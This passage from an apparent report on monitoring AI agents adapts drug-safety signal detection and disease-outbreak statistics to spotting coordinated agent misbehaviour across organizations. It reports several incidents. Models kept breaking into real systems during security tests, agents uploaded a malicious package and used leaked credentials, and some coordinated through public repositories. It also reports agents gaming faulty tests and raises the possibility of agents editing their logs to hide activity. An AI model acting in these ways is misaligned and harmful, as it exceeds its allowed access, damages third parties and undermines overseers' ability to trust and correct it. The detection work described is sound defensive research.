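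A strict correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alert by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of even one false alert across all 5,000 pairs at 5% means allowing each test only a 1 in 100,000 chance of one. A pair with an expected count of 4 would then need 16 reports instead of nine to trigger an alert. The screen would raise few false alerts, but a real problem could grow for weeks before reaching 16 reports.

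Model X would pass even this test. If reports were independent and 2.2 were expected, 12 or more would occur only about once in 280,000 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for model X's reports, though a shared cause, publicity or the kind of work could still account for them.

A middle course is to rank the alerts and investigate as many as the staff can manage, starting with pairs that involve several organizations, or with behaviors that would matter most if the alert were real, such as avoiding logs. Researchers often ignore the problem of multiple testing. A review of 92 drug-safety studies, cited by Cutroneo and colleagues, found that most had not dealt with it adequately.

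### How well the method finds known drug reactions

Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 alerts for the years 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% were probably effects of the disease the drug was treating, and 17% needed further evaluation.

The 70% is encouraging because the formula found real reactions without using any medical knowledge. But the study does not show how many known reactions the formula missed, and the 15 drugs were the new ones with the most reports, which helps any statistical method. The 17% amounts to about 82 alerts, or five or six per drug, that somebody had to examine.

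Banks and colleagues ran a harder test on VAERS, where about 70 vaccines and 989 symptom codes made 69,230 possible pairs. Of these, 14,800 had at least one report, and 1,596 of those met the criteria of Evans and colleagues. The researchers compared the results with 32 pairs that an expert committee had accepted as causal, such as live polio vaccine and polio. Nine of the 32 had no reports. The top 100 pairs by each of three methods included only two or three of the 32, and any two methods shared 42 to 67 of their top 100 pairs.

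This result is less serious than it sounds, because a pair can deserve an alert without ranking in the top 100. Several of the accepted reactions, such as severe allergic reactions, also occur after many vaccines, so they may not stand out for any one of them. Still, the study shows that the ranking is a poor guide to which alerts are real.

No formula is clearly best. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a comparison of several methods across databases from national agencies, international organizations and drug companies. Performance varied greatly between databases, and settings that caught more true reactions usually produced more false alerts. PROTECT concluded that the choice of formula can depend on ease of use, while the threshold should reflect how early the agency wants to learn of a possible problem and how many alerts it can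 handle. A new clearing house could reasonably start with the PRR, since members can check the arithmetic themselves, and focus on setting the threshold.

### RotaShield

On August 31, 1998, the US government licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with one of 4,633 in the control group. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the label still listed intussusception as a possible side effect. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, VAERS was also given a search term for it before reports arrived.

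VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccine between December 18, 1998, and June 2, 1999. In the previous eight years, it had received four for all other vaccines combined. Most of the infants in the ten reports had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually the first. CDC began two larger studies and alerted its vaccine advisory committee on June 17, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004).

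By July 7 there were 15 reports from seven states. California and Pennsylvania had four each, and each of the other five states had one or two. Twelve of the 15 infants had become ill within a week of a dose.

The evidence looked weaker when set against the number of doses. About 1.5 million had been given, and intussusception also occurs without any vaccine. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999) calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance alone in the week after a dose. VAERS had 12, so a simple comparison with the background rate showed no excess.

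CDC nevertheless recommended on July 16 that doctors postpone the vaccine. Its staff knew that many cases go unreported, so the true number was probably well above 12. Early data from a Californian health insurer and from Minnesota also showed roughly 300 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after a dose, compared with a usual rate of about 50. Neither was conclusive. The Californian estimate was a 5.7-fold rise in risk, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. But the next rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country, so postponing vaccination until better data arrived would do little harm.

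The announcement prompted many more reports. By the end of 1999, VAERS had 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before August 15. In *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine*, Zanardi, Haber and colleagues (2001) counted 98 confirmed cases. Sixty of these occurred within a week of vaccination, compared with an expected 7 to 16. The publicity brought out real cases that doctors had not reported, but nobody could have known that from the number of reports alone.

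Studies with proper comparison groups confirmed the link. One, covering 19 states, found that infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after the first dose as unvaccinated infants were. Another, of 463,277 children, put the figure at 30 times. The extra risk was still small, between one case per 5,000 vaccinated infants and one per 11,000. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

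Pooled reporting succeeded with RotaShield, but the case only partly tests the formulas. CDC staff were already watching for intussusception and noticed the pattern in a handful of reports. When Banks and colleagues later ranked all the vaccine-event pairs in VAERS, RotaShield and intussusception made the top 100 under the three better methods. The pair missed the top 100 under the unadjusted PRR because too many pairs with only one report ranked above it.

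The conditions were also unusually favorable. The illness was distinctive, doctors could confirm it with an X-ray, it followed the dose within days, and CDC knew roughly how many doses infants had received. Even so, seven months passed between the first report and the recommendation. An agent's unrequested message is harder to interpret, and few clearing houses for AI would know how many tasks agents had performed, which they would need to calculate a rate.

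### A reporting system for AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States build a system of this kind for AI. It argues that regulators need a steady supply of reports from real use because they can't foresee how general-purpose models will fail and know much less than the developers do. The design draws on 21 studies of existing reporting systems and a comparison of 11 systems, including those for drugs, vaccines, aviation and cyberattacks.

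Their proposal would require developers to report a short, clearly defined list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and emergent malicious behavior. Users and companies that build on the models could voluntarily report less serious harms. Prompt and honest reporters would get some protection from penalties, and the government would review the list regularly as the technology changed. Reports would go through existing channels where possible, so a failure in an AI medical device would go to the FDA and one in aviation to NASA's reporting system.

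*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also supports adverse event reporting for AI. Gailmard, Spence and Daniel Ho worked on both documents, so this support is not independent.

Gailmard and colleagues are fairly brief about what does not carry over from other fields. They name disagreement over definitions, rapid technical change and the variety of ways in which people use AI. All three would affect the two-by-two table:

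- **Definitions** decide which cell a report goes in. Doctors broadly agree on what intussusception is, but two companies may not agree on what counts as unrequested contact.
- **Technical change** empties the rows. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, while a model version may last months and starts with no reports. Combining versions gives a longer history but can hide a fault that only the newest one has.
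- **Varied use** makes the comparison group less suitable, as when one model does most of the work in software with many agents.

They also acknowledge that their design would still need a denominator, such as how often people give a model a certain kind of prompt. They add that it depends on people recognizing a reportable event, which is hard when the sign is one odd message.

Gailmard and colleagues' narrow starting list makes sense for a regulator with few staff, but it is less suited to detecting weak signals, because disproportionality analysis needs a large and varied pool of reports for comparison. If the list reduced the pool from 20,000 reports to 200 in the same proportions, model X would have four reports, and probably none would mention contact with another agent. Sending reports to separate agencies would shrink the pool further unless one body could search them all. Gailmard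 and colleagues call for cross-referencing between agencies and suggest a central AI office. For detecting weak signals, that office would be the most important part of their plan.

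## Detecting small rises at many organizations at once

Comparing models can't reveal a behavior that becomes more common in all of them in the same month. It also relies on reports, and organizations don't file one when their agents open 24 outside accounts in a day instead of the usual 20. A clearing house could detect such small rises if its members sent daily counts of each listed behavior and software compared the counts with those from earlier days.

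Syndromic surveillance works in much the same way. In New York City, software searches emergency patients' complaints for keywords and sorts the visits into groups such as diarrhea, vomiting and respiratory illness. The health department then looks for an unusual rise in each group.

### From a baseline to a running total

A *baseline* is the count to expect on a normal day, together with how much it usually varies. One common method takes the average of the previous seven days and their standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical day strays from the average. It then converts today's count into a score:

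z = (today's count − average) / standard deviation

A count at least three standard deviations above the baseline raises an alert. If a company's agents usually open 20 outside accounts a day, with a standard deviation of 4, they would have to open 32 in one day to trigger one. A lasting rise to 25 would probably go unnoticed, and within a week it would become the new baseline.

The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, catches lasting rises by adding up small excesses:

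S(today) = max[0, S(yesterday) + z − k]

The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and is usually about half the size of the rise one wants to catch. The total never falls below zero, so a quiet month can't cancel out a later rise. This run uses the company's normal average of 20, a k of 0.5 and an alarm when the total exceeds 4:

| Day | Accounts opened | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
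| 1 | 21 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 27 | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| 7 | 26 | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 25 | 1.25 | 4.50, alarm |

No day in this run is even two standard deviations above average, but the alarm goes off on the sixth day of the rise.

The method is much weaker against smaller rises. If the scores follow a bell curve, a site where nothing has changed will have a false alarm about every 11 months at these settings. A site whose average has risen by 0.3 standard deviations will take about two months to produce a true alarm. During that time, 200 unaffected sites would together produce around four false alarms a week.

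### Adding the scores together

Suppose all 200 sites see a rise of 0.3 standard deviations on the same day. For the company above, that is about one extra account, which nobody would notice. The clearing house can add the 200 scores and divide by the square root of 200, so that the result has a standard deviation of 1 when the sites are independent:

(200 × 0.3) / √200 ≈ 4.2

A combined score that high would occur by chance about once in 90,000 days. A CUSUM of the combined score would usually raise an alarm on the first or second day, compared with two months at a single site.

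The sum works less well if only a few sites see a rise, because ordinary variation at the other sites obscures it. If 10 of the 200 sites see a rise of 3 standard deviations and the rest see none, the combined score is (10 × 3) / √200, or about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a score that high about every two months.

Counting the sites with extreme counts works better in this case. The *p-value* of a site's count is the chance of a count at least that high if nothing has changed. About 2 of 200 unaffected sites will have a p-value below 0.01 on any given day.

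| What happened | Combined score | How often by chance | Sites with p below 0.01 | How often by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 sites rise by 0.3 | 4.2 | Once in 90,000 days | About 4 | Once in 7 days |
| 10 sites rise by 3 | 2.1 | Once in 60 days | About 9 | Once in 4,700 days |

A clearing house won't know in advance which kind of rise to expect, so it should run both tests and accept a few more false alarms.

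### Higher criticism

The 0.01 cutoff in the table was arbitrary, and another might have separated the affected sites more clearly. The statistician John Tukey had proposed counting the significant results at one fixed level and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. In his example, a psychologist finds 11 results significant at the 5% level, but ran 250 tests, so chance alone should have produced 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea by trying every cutoff and keeping the result that departs most from chance. One use they suggest is detecting a biological attack while only a few places show a slight rise in symptoms.

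Their statistic sorts the n p-values from smallest to largest and writes p₍ᵢ₎ for the one in position i:

HC = max over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √[p₍ᵢ₎ × (1 − p₍ᵢ₎)]

Here i/n is the share of sites with a p-value of p₍ᵢ₎ or less, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share that chance would produce. The denominator puts the gap on the scale of a standard score. In the example, if the ninth-smallest p-value is 0.01, that position contributes:

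√200 × (0.045 − 0.01) / √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 5.0

A value of 5 is weaker evidence than it would be for a single score, because the formula takes the maximum of many scores. One site with a tiny p-value can also push it up. With 200 unaffected sites, the maximum exceeds 5 on about one day in 20. A common variant ignores p-values below 1/n (0.005 here), which reduces this to less than once in 500 days. A clearing house should use this variant and set its alarm level by simulation.

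Some rises are too small or too rare for any test to detect. Donoho and Jin describe the number of affected sites as n^(1−β), so a larger β means fewer sites, and the size of the rise as √(2r ln n), so a larger r means a bigger rise. The *detection boundary*, which they take from earlier work by the mathematician Yuri Ingster, is the smallest r that any test can detect:

- r = β − ½, when β is between ½ and ¾
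- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between ¾ and 1

As the number of sites grows, the best possible test becomes almost certain to detect a rise above this boundary, while every test fails below it. Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism also succeeds everywhere above the boundary. Unlike the best possible test, it doesn't require the user to specify how many sites are affected or by how much.

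For 200 sites, a β of ½ corresponds to about 14 affected sites, and ¾ to about four. With many more than 14 affected, a simple sum starts to work. With fewer than four, looking only at the most extreme site does about as well as higher criticism. The boundary is a rise of about 0.8 standard deviations for 10 affected sites and 2.1 for two. These figures are too optimistic for a real network, because the theory describes what happens as n approaches infinity. Ten sites that each rose by 0.8 standard deviations would add less than 0.6 to the combined score of all 200 sites, and no test would find them reliably in one day.

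Accumulating evidence over several days makes small rises easier to detect. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) describes a method that keeps a running total of evidence, called a CUSUM, at every site. At each time step, it converts the totals to p-values and combines them by higher criticism. In simulations, this usually detected a change in a few streams sooner than other methods. The paper also proves that the method's detection delay approaches the theoretical minimum for its model, which assumes independent streams with normally distributed variation.

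The method also lists suspect sites, which are those with p-values at or below the one where the maximum occurs. In the example, the list would contain nine sites, about two of them by chance.

### Scanning groups of related sites

The tests so far ignore how the affected sites are related. Ten hospitals with a slight rise in diarrhea are more worrying if they are in the same neighborhood, and a *space-time scan statistic* searches for such clusters. Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues (2005), in *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection*, developed a version for New York City that needs only case counts:

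1. Draw circles of many sizes around points across the city, up to a radius of 5 kilometers.
2. For each circle, count the cases over the last one to seven days.
3. Calculate the expected number by multiplying each area's usual share of cases by the citywide total for each day.
4. Find the circle and period with the most unusual excess.
5. Shuffle the dates of the cases 999 times, repeat the search each time, and see how often chance produces an equally unusual excess.

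The shuffling solves the problem of testing thousands of overlapping circles, because every shuffled dataset goes through the same search.

The team applied the scan to a year of past data as if each day were the present. For February 9, 2002, it flagged a cluster in the southern Bronx and northern Manhattan, with 63 diarrhea visits in two days when 34.7 were expected. A cluster that unusual would occur by chance about once every five and a half years. Visits rose sharply across the city starting the next day, probably because of rotavirus.

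Physical distance means little for AI agents, so a clearing house would need another way to decide which sites are neighbors. Costa and Kulldorff (2014), in *Maximum linkage space-time permutation scan statistics for disease outbreak detection*, build clusters from a network of links instead of using circles. For AI, software could link organizations that use the same model version, tool, supplier or cloud network, or whose agents contact the same outside service.

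Suppose the customers of one supplier usually have 10% of all unneeded accounts. If organizations across the network find 300 such accounts in three days, about 30 should belong to those customers. If 55 do, the scan compares that excess with the largest excesses in the shuffled data. What a cluster suggests depends on what the organizations in it share. If they use the same outside service, agents might be meeting there, but if they run the same model version, the cluster could easily be the result of an update.

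The scan misses a rise that starts everywhere at once, because it calculates expected counts from each day's total, which the rise also increases. Kulldorff and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside tests of the citywide count. A clearing house would similarly need the combined score to detect an AI behavior that appeared in all its groups on the same day.

### How growth imitates an attack

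All these calculations assume that normal activity stays about the same from week to week, but AI use may be growing too fast for that. Suppose a site's agents produce 100 listed events a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and use grows by 5% a week. A baseline from the previous seven days is on average four days old, so today's count will be nearly 3%, or 0.28 standard deviations, above it even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed. If all 200 sites grow at this rate, the combined score will average 3.9 every day.

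Dividing each count by the number of agent tasks removes this effect if events per task stay constant. But Kulldorff and colleagues warn that a sales promotion can distort a pharmacy's total sales and so hide a real rise in one type of medicine. Similarly, if an AI company gave away a million simple tasks, events per task would fall even if agents elsewhere had started to coordinate. Calculating separate rates for different kinds of work would reduce this distortion.

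A new model release can change the rate overnight. Restarting the baseline leaves a seven-day method without a full baseline for a week, and any behavior that agents begin that week will look normal afterward. A comparison group is better when one is available. If half the deployers switch on Monday and half the following Monday, the clearing house can compare the two halves during the week in between. It can also compare deployers on the new version with each other, since a rise at only a few of them is harder to attribute to the release.

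### Sites that move together and counts that are wrong

Even slight dependence between sites can make the combined score misleading. If every pair of sites has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because they all get busy on the same days, the standard deviation of the combined score is 3.3 instead of 1. A score of 4.2 then occurs by chance about one day in 10 instead of once in 90,000. A clearing house should measure how much the combined score has varied in the past rather than rely on the formula. Gong and colleagues note that higher criticism still works under mild dependence and that statisticians have a procedure for stronger dependence.

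The counts also have to be accurate and complete. If half the sites can't see the behavior, or hide it, the combined score in the first example falls from 4.2 to 2.1. Missing data can do even more harm. If a site normally counts 100 events, with a standard deviation of 10, and software records a missing file as zero, the site scores −10. That cancels a rise of 0.3 standard deviations at each of 33 other sites. When New York first tried its scan, missing hospital data produced several highly significant but false outbreaks. Agents that can edit their own logs could create gaps deliberately, so it is worth calling any site that stops sending counts.

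### How well syndromic surveillance has worked

New York's syndromic surveillance has been disappointing for small outbreaks. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, by Balter, Weiss and colleagues, reviewed 236 signals of vomiting or diarrhea between November 2001 and August 2004. Of the 98 citywide signals, 73 came during the usual seasonal outbreaks. None of the 138 local signals led investigators to an outbreak. Over the same period, the city learned by other means of 49 gastrointestinal outbreaks, none of which the system had detected.

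In 36 of those outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency department. The system missed others because the hospital was not part of it, the patients came over several days or weeks, or staff recorded a group of patients under a label such as "school incident". A clearing house for AI could likewise miss misbehavior because some sites don't take part, the events are too spread out to notice, or its software can't classify the descriptions.

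One outbreak at a grade school made 150 children ill, and 65 of them went to the same emergency department, which was not in the system. Balter and colleagues later added its data and found a significant cluster in the school's zip code, with six cases where 0.2 were expected. They concluded that the cluster probably wouldn't have led to an investigation, because 24 of the 138 local signals had a larger excess. Separate tests for each age group and combination of symptoms would have made the cluster stand out more, but would have added 296 signals a year.

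These findings seem to contradict those of Kulldorff and colleagues, who found that local clusters in the same city came just before citywide outbreaks. However, Kulldorff and colleagues counted a cluster as a success if a citywide rise followed, while Balter and colleagues asked whether anybody had established a link between the patients. Staff documented only 20 of the 236 investigations in writing, so some real clusters may have gone unrecognized. The scan may give early notice of a large outbreak even though few of its local alerts can be confirmed.

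Mathes, Lall and colleagues later tested detection methods by adding simulated outbreaks, most of them small, to real New York data (*Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, 2017). They set each method to give a false alarm on about one day in 20. The best citywide method, which forecasts each day's count from recent levels, trends and seasons, detected 19% of the outbreaks. The seven-day baseline detected 13% and CUSUM less than 2%. The best local method detected 3%, and the local scan developed by Kulldorff and colleagues detected none. For every method, fewer than 7% of alerts were true.

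The test was harsh in one respect, because it counted any real outbreak in the data as a false alarm. The results are also hard to reconcile, because the best method's detection rate ranges from 27% to 95% across sizes and types of outbreak, which can't average to 19%. The safest conclusion is that the methods often detected large rises and usually missed small ones. CUSUM's poor result may be partly due to its settings, since Mathes and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it beat the seven-day baseline in several scenarios.

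### When an alert doctor is faster

CUSUM sometimes detects a large anthrax attack before doctors do, but only shortly before. In *Evaluating Detection of an Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak*, Buckeridge, Owens and colleagues (2006) simulated 3,000 releases of anthrax near Norfolk, Virginia, and added the resulting patients to real clinic records. In the simulations, doctors who ordered routine blood tests identified the first case about four days after the release.

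| False alarms | Attacks that surveillance detected first | Average time gained |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 days | 51% to 59% | About a day |
| One every 40 days | 19% to 28% | About 8 hours |

Detecting an attack a day earlier could save thousands of lives, because people could get antibiotics sooner. But Buckeridge and colleagues point out that some health departments wait a day for a second alarm before acting, which could cancel the gain. The model also assumed between 15,000 and 49,000 infections on average, so we can learn little from it about small attacks.

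The anthrax attacks of 2001 were too small and scattered for syndromic surveillance to detect. *Syndromic Surveillance and Bioterrorism-related Epidemics* (Buehler, Berkelman and colleagues, 2003) examined the 11 patients who had inhaled the bacteria. Only four had sought care before they needed to be hospitalized, and those four left with three different diagnoses among them. For eight of the 11, a routine test pointed to anthrax within about a day. The review *Biosurveillance* adds that doctors and laboratory technicians, not surveillance systems, also identified the first US cases of West Nile virus in 1999.

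Buehler and colleagues explain that doctors are better at detecting an outbreak when some patients become severely ill early and a routine test gives a clear answer, while counts are better when many people have mild, vague symptoms for a long time. The same should be true of detecting misbehavior by AI agents. An engineer who recognizes the name of a company server in another company's logs doesn't need a baseline, but no individual could recognize a slight rise in unneeded accounts at 200 companies.

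The review *Syndromic Surveillance* (Getsova and Rangelova, 2026) gives more favorable figures, citing outbreaks detected 2 to 14 days before standard laboratory reporting. Laboratory reporting is slower than a phone call from a doctor, so this comparison is easier than the one in the anthrax study. Getsova and Rangelova selected studies to illustrate different systems, did not weight them by quality, and describe the evidence as mixed. The evidence is also sparse; Colón-González, Lake and colleagues (2018) observed in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* that very few studies had evaluated how well these systems perform.

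### Google Flu Trends

In November 2008, Google began publishing estimates of flu activity based on what people typed into its search engine. It had tested the 50 million most common searches against official figures for doctor visits and kept the 45 that matched best. The estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that the original Google Flu Trends model accounted for 91% of the weekly variation in national figures for flu-like illness during the years Google had used to build it, but only 64% afterward. The model missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009. At the peak, flu-like illness made up 14.3% of emergency visits in New York City, while the model's estimate for New York was 1.4%.

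Google revised the model that autumn, but three years later the revised model overestimated flu instead. It estimated that flu-like illness accounted for 10.6% of US doctor visits at the peak of the 2012–13 season, when the official figure was 6.1%. It also put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

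Olson and colleagues suggest that people's search habits had changed, and that the later epidemics differed from those in the original data in season, place and age group. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the service's bad reputation is probably undeserved, because the best-known criticism followed an unusually bad season. But missing a pandemic is still a serious failure for an early-warning system.

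A clearing house would face the same danger if it chose its measures by how well they matched past incidents, because with only a few incidents to match, many irrelevant measures would fit by chance. It would also find errors more slowly, because it would have no official count of coordinated AI action to check against, whereas Google's critics could check its estimates against official counts every week.

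### When daily counts are too slow

Daily counts suit behavior that builds up over weeks, such as agents opening accounts, using more computing power than their tasks need or keeping prices high across a market. The agents on the German wiki posted for about six weeks, so a method that needed several days to detect them could still have helped.

Daily counts are too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York's health department analyzes each day's visits about 12 hours after the day ends. On that schedule, the count for July 9, the first day of recorded activity against Hugging Face, would have been ready around noon on July 10, and the agents were inside by July 11. Detecting a small rise would have taken more days of counts. Ten days later, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets in less than six hours, before a daily count could have been complete. For break-ins, credential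 theft and agents that copy themselves, a clearing house needs to match indicators as reports arrive, and each site needs its own alarms and the authority to pause its agents.

Counting every hour would help only with large rises. The rise that gives a combined score of 4.2 over a day gives only about 0.9 over an hour, because random variation is larger relative to a small count. If agents steal a model's weights once, from one company, no count will rise enough to detect at any interval.

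## Telling coordination from a shared cause

An alert from any of these tests means that a behavior is appearing more often, or at more sites, than expected, which doesn't necessarily mean that agents are working together. If agents at a dozen companies start opening accounts on the same file-sharing service in one week, they may be following a plan. But a model update, a prompt that many people copied from the same tutorial, or a broken test could have the same effect, and a news story about the service could make staff notice accounts that had been there for months.

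### Seven explanations for the same reports

Each explanation makes a prediction that sets it apart from the others.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Chance | Data collected after the alert show the usual background rate at once |
| Changed reporting | Reports rise, but automatic counts from the same sites stay flat |
| Shared technical cause | The behavior stops when someone removes the cause, even if agents can still reach each other |
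| Similar behavior by copies of one model | A new copy given the same task in isolation does the same thing, and other models do not |
| Imitation | Agents do it after seeing another agent do it, each for its own task |
| Communication between agents | Agents do different things that fit together, using information they got from each other |
| One human operator | Agents with no contact, perhaps on different models, share payment details, login addresses or wording in their instructions |

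Finding a shared fault lowers the probability of coordination but doesn't rule it out, because the fault can be what lets agents coordinate. In OpenAI's tests, the faulty setup made the coordination possible by giving agents a shared package store where they could leave each other messages.

### Four checks, in order

Later data should show whether a pattern is due to chance, and automatic counts should show whether it is due to a change in reporting. The clearing house can then run four checks, starting with the one that needs the least access to anyone's logs.

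The analysis should begin by comparing sites with and without the suspected cause. Suppose 12 of 40 sites report an anomaly that normally appears at 10% of sites, and 25 of the 40 have installed a new model version. If 11 of the 12 are sites with the update, the update is the likely cause, because only one of the other 15 sites has the anomaly, which is about what the background rate would produce. If only 7 of the 12 have the update, the anomaly is about as common without it (5 of 15 sites, or 33%) as with it (7 of 25, or 28%), so the update explains little.

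An 11–1 split would also appear if only the new version were able or inclined to coordinate. Some of the updated sites could test for this by keeping the new version but blocking the outside service where agents might be meeting. This would disrupt a plan that relied on the service, but a bug that doesn't involve the service would continue.

The next check is timing. A faulty update should cause trouble soon after each site installs it, regardless of which agents have been in contact. Behavior that passes between agents should follow contact, as when an agent reads a page and acts on it an hour later. If several agents acted before they read the page, the page can't have prompted them. This check requires the times of the events, because report dates mostly reflect when people looked.

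The clearing house should then check whether the actions are complementary or identical. A hundred copies of an agent with the same bug tend to repeat one act, such as downloading the same file. Agents working together have reason to divide the work, so one might look for passwords while another tries them. Variety alone is weak evidence, since agents with different jobs do different things. Evidence that one agent is using another's output is stronger.

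The last check is for information at one site that could only have come from another. If a shipping company's agent logs in with a password that had existed only on a hospital's server, the password must have left that server, but investigators still have to rule out a common source, such as a public leak. Sites can make this check easier by planting a unique, harmless string in their files and watching for it elsewhere. Even a confirmed transfer doesn't show that the agents had a common purpose.

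### The test incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between July 30 and September 18, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. To outsiders, it looked as if four rival companies' models had all started doing this within weeks of each other.

The incidents shared a supplier, Irregular, which builds security tests for AI developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three happened in Irregular's tests. The models had to break into a simulated target and find hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Meta also blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*,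 and OpenAI (2026) described the same fault. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Irregular said Google's case involved the same issue as the other labs'.

Some of the models also attacked the same victim. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* admits that the company gave a fictional target a name that turned out to match a real domain. Models from several of its customers then mistook the real site for part of the exercise. If the site's owner and the developers had all reported the domain to a clearing house, matching software would have given it great weight as a rare indicator. The match would have correctly linked the attacks, but it would not have been evidence that the models had coordinated, because the test had supplied the name.

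The comparison of tests with and without the fault also suggests a shared cause. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, then found a fourth among transcripts its search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, and all four came from the same supplier's tests.

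This comparison is weaker than it looks, because few of the other transcripts would have combined open internet access with an instruction to attack something. Those conditions can also arise without an error like Irregular's. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately switched on internet access for a security test, according to its *Incident Report*. Agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The shared cause is therefore probably not just one supplier's mistake, but the combination of an instruction to attack, a live internet connection and unclear limits on what the agent may touch.

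The timing doesn't suggest coordination either. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January, the earliest of its other three from April, and Google's from May. The announcements came close together because companies had started looking. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and Anthropic began its review two days later in response. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. If a clearing house had sorted these cases by the date it heard of them, the break-ins would have wrongly appeared to happen close together.

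The models did not divide up the work either. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven runs. In each run, one copy of Claude worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In four of these runs, Claude attacked the same company, duplicating effort. In another incident, the model uploaded a malicious package to the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In a third, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to coordinate with other agents.

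Anthropic made that last finding itself, although it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. Google and Meta released only short statements, so the conclusion about their models relies mainly on the companies' common supplier. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as calling its case similar to those at other companies. Coordination is unlikely in all these incidents, but the evidence against it is much stronger for Anthropic's incidents than for the others.

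### A shared fault does not explain everything

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgment in September after resampling the transcripts (restarting the model partway through with different evidence). Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The misconfiguration let Mythos 5 reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why the model kept attacking them.

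Resampling could also help test for coordination. A developer could remove another agent's message from a transcript, run the model again many times and see how often it still took the same action. If it did so just as often as with the message, the message probably didn't cause the action.

A shared cause also makes incidents harder to count. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026) puts the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases in one entry. Irregular writes that they came from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents", but Anthropic describes three different scenarios and three victims. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". A clearing house should record causes and events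 separately. Otherwise it may overlook victims, or treat four developers' reports as four independent signals.

The AISI test shows why one label may not fit a whole case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The last of the four checks would have raised an alert because the token came from another agent, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the two agents had a common plan. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes something closer to coordination in the same test. Copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

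### Cheating that spreads without a plan

Imitation is hard to classify as coordination or a shared cause because it involves contact between agents but no common goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on imitation. They covered six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem. In nearly all conditions, one of the tests for its code was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

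When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. In another experiment, Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it. The sentence was therefore a shared cause of the first cheats.

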